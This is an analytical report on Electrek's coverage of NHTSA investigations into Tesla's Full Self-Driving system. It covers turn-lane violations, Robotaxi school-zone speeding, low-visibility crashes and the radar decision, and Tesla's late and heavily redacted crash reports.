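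The article gets several details wrong. Lambert wrote that documented violations had jumped 60 percent by December, but they rose from 58 to 80, or about 38 percent. NHTSA was also more cautious than Lambert, writing that the reports "may relate" to the alleged defect. He cited reports that the agency had presented the first extension as a "final accommodation", but according to its January memo, Tesla already expected to ask for a second. He also wrote that Tesla should have answered the remaining questions by January 19, but NHTSA had moved the deadline for nearly all of them to February 23.

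His main criticism is stronger than these details suggest. NHTSA granted the second extension even though Tesla had asked two business days ahead instead of the required five. Tesla made its last two requests after the answers had been due on February 23, and NHTSA extended the deadline to April 13 and then to April 17. None of the four memos mentions a penalty.

The March 4 memo also records an agreement that Tesla's material on tests and software changes would cover only FSD (Supervised). The 2023 remedy was for FSD Beta, so this part of the response may not help ODI learn why that remedy didn't fix the turn-lane problem.

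NHTSA and Tesla met several times about the violations in early 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). On September 2, the case was still a preliminary evaluation, with about 80 reports and no recall, according to the Chinese news article *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (Sina, 2026). It had by then lasted nearly eleven months, compared with a target of four. In 2023, Tesla agreed to a recall 13 days after NHTSA raised its concerns, although the agency had already tested the software by then.

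### Robotaxis in school zones

PE25012 covers only the versions of FSD that a driver supervises, so it excludes the driverless cars that worried Lambert. The petition that NHTSA received on September 23, 2026 does cover them, alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes. Three come from social media videos linked in the petition, and the fourth appears to be the petitioner's own complaint.

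In his October 12 article, Lambert wrote that the case was "not an investigation (yet)". A Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026), called the same step a "preliminary probe" but explained that NHTSA had not decided whether to open a full investigation. Lambert also questioned the agency's estimate of 1,000 vehicles. Volunteers had found only a few dozen active cars in June, so he thought the estimate might count every car that Tesla had certified with the Texas motor-vehicle department, including many not in service.

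Speeding where the limit changes was one of the faults in the 2023 recall. Lambert pointed out that videos from the Robotaxi launch in June 2025 also showed cars speeding. NHTSA contacted Tesla about online videos of the service that month, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Contacts Tesla on Robotaxi Issues Seen in Online Videos* (2025). In 2023, Tesla could point to a driver who was supposed to correct the car's speed, but a passenger in a driverless taxi has no such duty. NHTSA has 120 days from receiving the petition to grant or deny it, and Lambert calculated the deadline as January 21, 2027.

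## Crashes in glare, fog and dust, and Tesla's crash reports

FSD sees the road only through cameras, which glare, fog and dust can blind. Its degradation detection system should notice when that happens and warn the driver. In the crashes that ODI has reviewed, the warning failed in roughly this order:

1. The car entered glare, fog or dust, and the cameras' view deteriorated.
2. The degradation detection system missed the change, or detected it only just before the crash.
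3. FSD kept driving. In some crashes it lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.
4. The driver got no warning, or got one too late to brake or steer.

Drivers who see fog can't tell how well the cameras are working in it. In its July 2026 letter to Tesla, NHTSA wrote that the drivers in these crashes may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD, or that they themselves were responsible for stepping in.

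### From four crashes to nine

ODI opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 on October 17, 2024, after Tesla reported four crashes in glare, fog or dust under the Standing General Order. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), one crash killed a pedestrian, another caused an injury, and the evaluation covered 2,410,002 cars. Krisher reported in *Fog, dust, and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (2024) that the pedestrian died in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023.

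Michael Brooks, who runs the nonprofit Center for Auto Safety, told Krisher that the Autopilot investigation had put the responsibility on the driver and not examined why the cars failed to see emergency vehicles. NHTSA was now asking whether the system could detect hazards at all. Lambert had raised much the same issue about Autopilot in 2021.

In 2024 ODI described the defect as a failure to "react appropriately" to poor visibility. By 2026 it had narrowed this to a failure to detect that the cameras were seeing poorly and to warn the driver. Tesla could fix the narrower defect without making the cameras see better, as long as FSD alerted the driver in time. ODI still plans to evaluate how FSD itself performs in poor visibility.

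On March 18, 2026, ODI upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers 3,203,754 cars, including newer model years, and nine crashes, with the death count still at one. ODI also planned to analyze six recent incidents that might be related.

Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That effect could have been just an earlier warning that still came too late. ODI did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it was concerned about both the original and updated systems.

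In the document that closed the preliminary evaluation, NHTSA noted that Tesla had announced a "direct photon-counting" capability in April 2025 and had said it eliminated the problem of glare. ODI later asked which cars and software versions had the capability, and whether it would have helped in each crash.

### What Lambert added to ODI's findings

Lambert's article in Electrek the next day, *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, mostly follows ODI's document closely. He quoted the central finding, gave the dates of the fatal crash and the update, and pointed out that even Tesla did not think the update would have helped in most of the nine crashes.

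In his commentary, Lambert raised a fault that ODI had not mentioned. He wrote that condensation can form between a camera's lens and its outer cover in cold or humid weather, and that FSD sometimes keeps driving without detecting it. He called this exactly the kind of problem NHTSA was investigating, and argued that no software update could fully solve it.

ODI's examples, however, were conditions outside the car, and Lambert did not identify a crash that condensation had caused. Software can't keep a lens dry, as he rightly says, but it could recognize a blurred picture and warn the driver, which is the function ODI is examining.

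Lambert also wrote that this was the kind of case that "ends in a recall". The Autopilot case ended in one, and the fatal crash and ODI's doubts about the updated system make another plausible. But ODI upgraded the case to gather more information and could still close it without a recall, so "one step away" describes the procedure better than the likelihood of a recall. Lambert wrote that an engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months, which would run to September 2027. NHTSA aims to finish in twelve months, which would be March 2027.

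### Musk's case against radar

Lambert traces the visibility problem to Tesla's decision to stop using radar, which can measure distance and speed through fog and dust. Tesla began removing radar from new cars in May 2021 and soon started disabling it in cars already on the road. It developed the degradation detection system as part of this move to cameras alone, which it called Tesla Vision.

Former employees said that some Tesla engineers objected to giving up radar because they feared rain or bright sunlight could obscure the cameras and lead to crashes, and that Musk overruled them. Lambert covered these claims in Electrek's *Tesla engineers tried to convince Elon Musk not to give up radar* (2023) and called the situation "a little more complicated". Musk had told him in 2021 that cameras with very high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that no such radar existed.

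Two years later, Lambert used the same exchange against Musk in Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla's self-driving and I have the DMs* (2025). Musk had just claimed that radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, make cars less safe. Lambert treated the 2021 message as an admission that Musk knew otherwise. He added that he had told Musk at the time about existing high-definition radars, and that Musk did not respond on that point.

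Musk's position is more consistent than the headline suggests. In the 2021 messages he also argued that cameras had become so good that ordinary radar "actually reduces signal/noise", so a car would be safer without it. He made a similar argument in 2025 about sensors that disagree. If the radar detects an obstacle and the camera doesn't, the software has to choose which reading to use.

Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur whom Lambert quoted, replied that the software can combine the readings instead of choosing between them, producing a better estimate than either sensor could alone. To do this well, it must assess how reliable each sensor is at that moment. In thick dust, it should rely more on the radar, but it first has to detect that the camera images are poor. Radar would therefore give FSD useful information in these crashes, though FSD would still need to be good at detecting when its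 cameras are degraded.

Lambert conceded that Musk was "partly correct", because poorly combined sensors add noise. He pointed to Waymo's and Baidu's driverless taxis, which use several types of sensor, as evidence that engineers can solve this problem.

### "Radar Saves Us" and the July 2026 letter

ODI added radar to the federal investigation in its July letter. During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla had given ODI an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which ODI called "particularly relevant" to changes in the detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. ODI asked for all related communications, test records and technical reports.

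The document's contents are not public, as Lambert acknowledged in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe*, but he thought it "almost certainly" contained an analysis showing that radar catches things cameras miss. If so, he argued, NHTSA would have evidence that Tesla knew of a safety gap and a proven fix, and sold the camera-only system anyway.

ODI's description supports part of this inference, since the document apparently relates to the weaknesses of relying on cameras. But the title does not show who wrote the document, when, or whether Tesla's managers agreed with it. It might be a thorough safety study or one engineer's argument for keeping radar.

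Lambert also wrote that such evidence is "exactly what turns an Engineering Analysis into a recall", but NHTSA can seek a recall without it. What Tesla knew would matter more in deciding whether it should have filed a recall earlier.

Two other statements in the article overstate the evidence. Lambert wrote that Musk "privately admitted radar-plus-vision is safer", but the quotation he included shows that Musk said this only of high-resolution radar. Lambert also wrote that "people have died" in conditions the cameras can't handle, but ODI counts one death in this case.

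ODI also asked what Tesla told drivers. It quoted fifteen public statements, including Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's claim, in reply to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight, that it "can operate in all conditions". Lambert thought NHTSA was documenting the gap between Tesla's marketing and what FSD can do. Such claims are also relevant to the crashes, because a driver who believes them has less reason to take over in fog.

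In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. ODI asked Tesla why it made the changes and what tests it had done of their effect on drivers. Lambert described the changes as softening the warning, which seems fair, since a driver watching the road could easily miss a silent message on a screen. Tesla may have had a reason, such as alerts appearing too often, but has not given one publicly.

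A more sensitive detector catches more cases of poor visibility, but it may also warn the driver or slow the car for no reason. ODI asked Tesla to describe its changes since April 2023 that reduced false braking, and to say whether they made the software miss more real problems.

NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla six more weeks, until September 23, to answer eight of the 24 requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and the individual crashes. The answers about the public statements and the changed alert remained due on August 12. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have published Tesla's answers, requested a recall or closed the case.

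Lambert wrote in July that he had "very little hope" that NHTSA would be tough on Tesla over FSD, but he found this line of inquiry promising.

### Late and missing crash reports

ODI found most of the nine crashes through Tesla's own reports, some of which have come long after the crash. Tesla reported the Arizona death on June 27, 2024, seven months after the crash. At the time, companies had to report a fatal crash within one day of learning of it, so the delay alone does not prove that Tesla broke the rule.

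In August 2025, NHTSA announced a separate inquiry, AQ25002, into numerous crashes that Tesla had reported several months or more after they happened (Shepardson, 2025). Most had to be reported within one or five days (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it told the agency it had fixed. NHTSA followed up with formal questions in its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). Lambert still described the inquiry as open in October 2026.

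During the low-visibility investigation, Tesla told ODI that limits in its data and labeling had kept it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD on. ODI believed Tesla could have under-reported such crashes for part of the period as a result, so there may have been more than nine. Lambert saw a pattern in which Tesla "either can't or won't" provide clear data. ODI's account supports the first possibility and contains no accusation that Tesla hid crashes.

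Whether a crash is counted also depends on how soon before impact the software was on. The Standing General Order uses a limit of 30 seconds, and ODI uses 15 in the low-visibility case. Tesla uses five for its public safety statistics, according to a June 2026 letter to NHTSA from Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal (Senator Markey's office, 2026). If a driver takes over from FSD ten seconds before a crash, NHTSA's counts would include the crash but Tesla's statistics would not.

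### Lambert's search for fatal crashes

Tesla also redacts most of its crash reports, citing confidential business information. The public cannot see what happened, which software version the car had, or whether it was on a road approved for the system. In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, a page he started on September 1, Lambert (2026) calculated that Tesla redacts the description in 99.9 percent of its reports and found that GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none.

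Some details remain visible, including the city, month, vehicle, speed before the crash and time in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Lambert converts the time to local time and searches news and police reports for a fatal crash that matches. He then checks that no other crash in that place and month fits.

Tesla reported that a 2024 Model X killed a motorcyclist in Moraine, Ohio, at 00:09 UTC, or 8:09 p.m. local time. Police put the crash at about 8:15 p.m., and Electrek found no other fatal motorcycle crash there that month.

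By October 15, Lambert had matched nine crashes that the police and the press had reported without mentioning driver assistance.

| Place | Public account | Detail from Tesla's report |
|---|---|---|
| Clute, Texas | Car left the road and hit a park pool, possibly after a medical episode | 104 mph |
| Lake Mary, Florida | Truck hit a car standing in a freeway lane | 0 mph |
| Mesa, Arizona | Truck hit a car standing in a freeway lane | 0 mph |
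| Batavia, Illinois | Car turned left and struck a pickup | Turning left at 24 mph |
| Moraine, Ohio | "A sedan" killed a motorcyclist | The car was a Tesla Model X |
| Buena Vista Township, New Jersey | Car ran a stop sign | 4 mph |
| Vinemont, Alabama | Car left the highway and hit trees | 55 mph |
| Pattonsburg, Missouri | Car left the interstate and hit a guardrail | 73 mph |
| Vineland, New Jersey | Car crossed the median into oncoming traffic | Driver assistance engaged |

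The matching looks sound because so many independent details are unlikely to agree by chance. Lambert had also noticed that the Vineland crash was missing from the federal data, and it appeared in the next release. None of his nine summaries mentions glare, fog or dust, so they add little to the low-visibility case. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported three more deaths, drawn from an ongoing investigation, in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

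In eight of the nine cases, Tesla listed driver assistance as "verified engaged", but that does not show that the software caused the crash. The driver may have overridden the software or, under the 30-second rule, switched it off before impact. Another road user may also have been at fault.

A Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had overridden the car's driver-assistance system by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. NHTSA was also investigating the crash, Campbell reported in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026).

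Lambert recognizes this limit, but his headlines can obscure it. *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (Lambert, 2026) covered the Batavia death, but Tesla had confirmed only that driver assistance was engaged. Lambert inferred that it was FSD because the car was turning left at an intersection, which Autopilot cannot do. His inference is probably right, but the driver could have switched off Autopilot seconds earlier and made the turn by hand. Lambert also wrote that FSD was not necessarily at fault. For the Clute crash, Electrek acknowledged that the public file could not show which of the two systems was on.

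The two freeway deaths, 25 days apart, both involved a 2020 Model 3 standing in a live lane at night, as Popa reported in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (2026). The redacted descriptions might explain whether the software or the driver stopped the cars.

In May 2026, Tesla released the previously redacted descriptions of 17 crashes involving its robotaxis. Electrek concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of them, although some were concerning. The redactions are therefore weak evidence that the software is to blame, but they are still a good reason to publish the descriptions, as Lambert is asking.

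The totals have the same weakness. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted a record 236 crashes with driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. More driving could explain the record, but broader reporting rules cannot, because NHTSA had narrowed its criteria a year earlier. Lambert accepts that Tesla owners probably drive more miles with these systems than other companies' customers, though he still finds the monthly records worrying. Markey and Blumenthal have asked NHTSA to make companies report mileage with their crashes.
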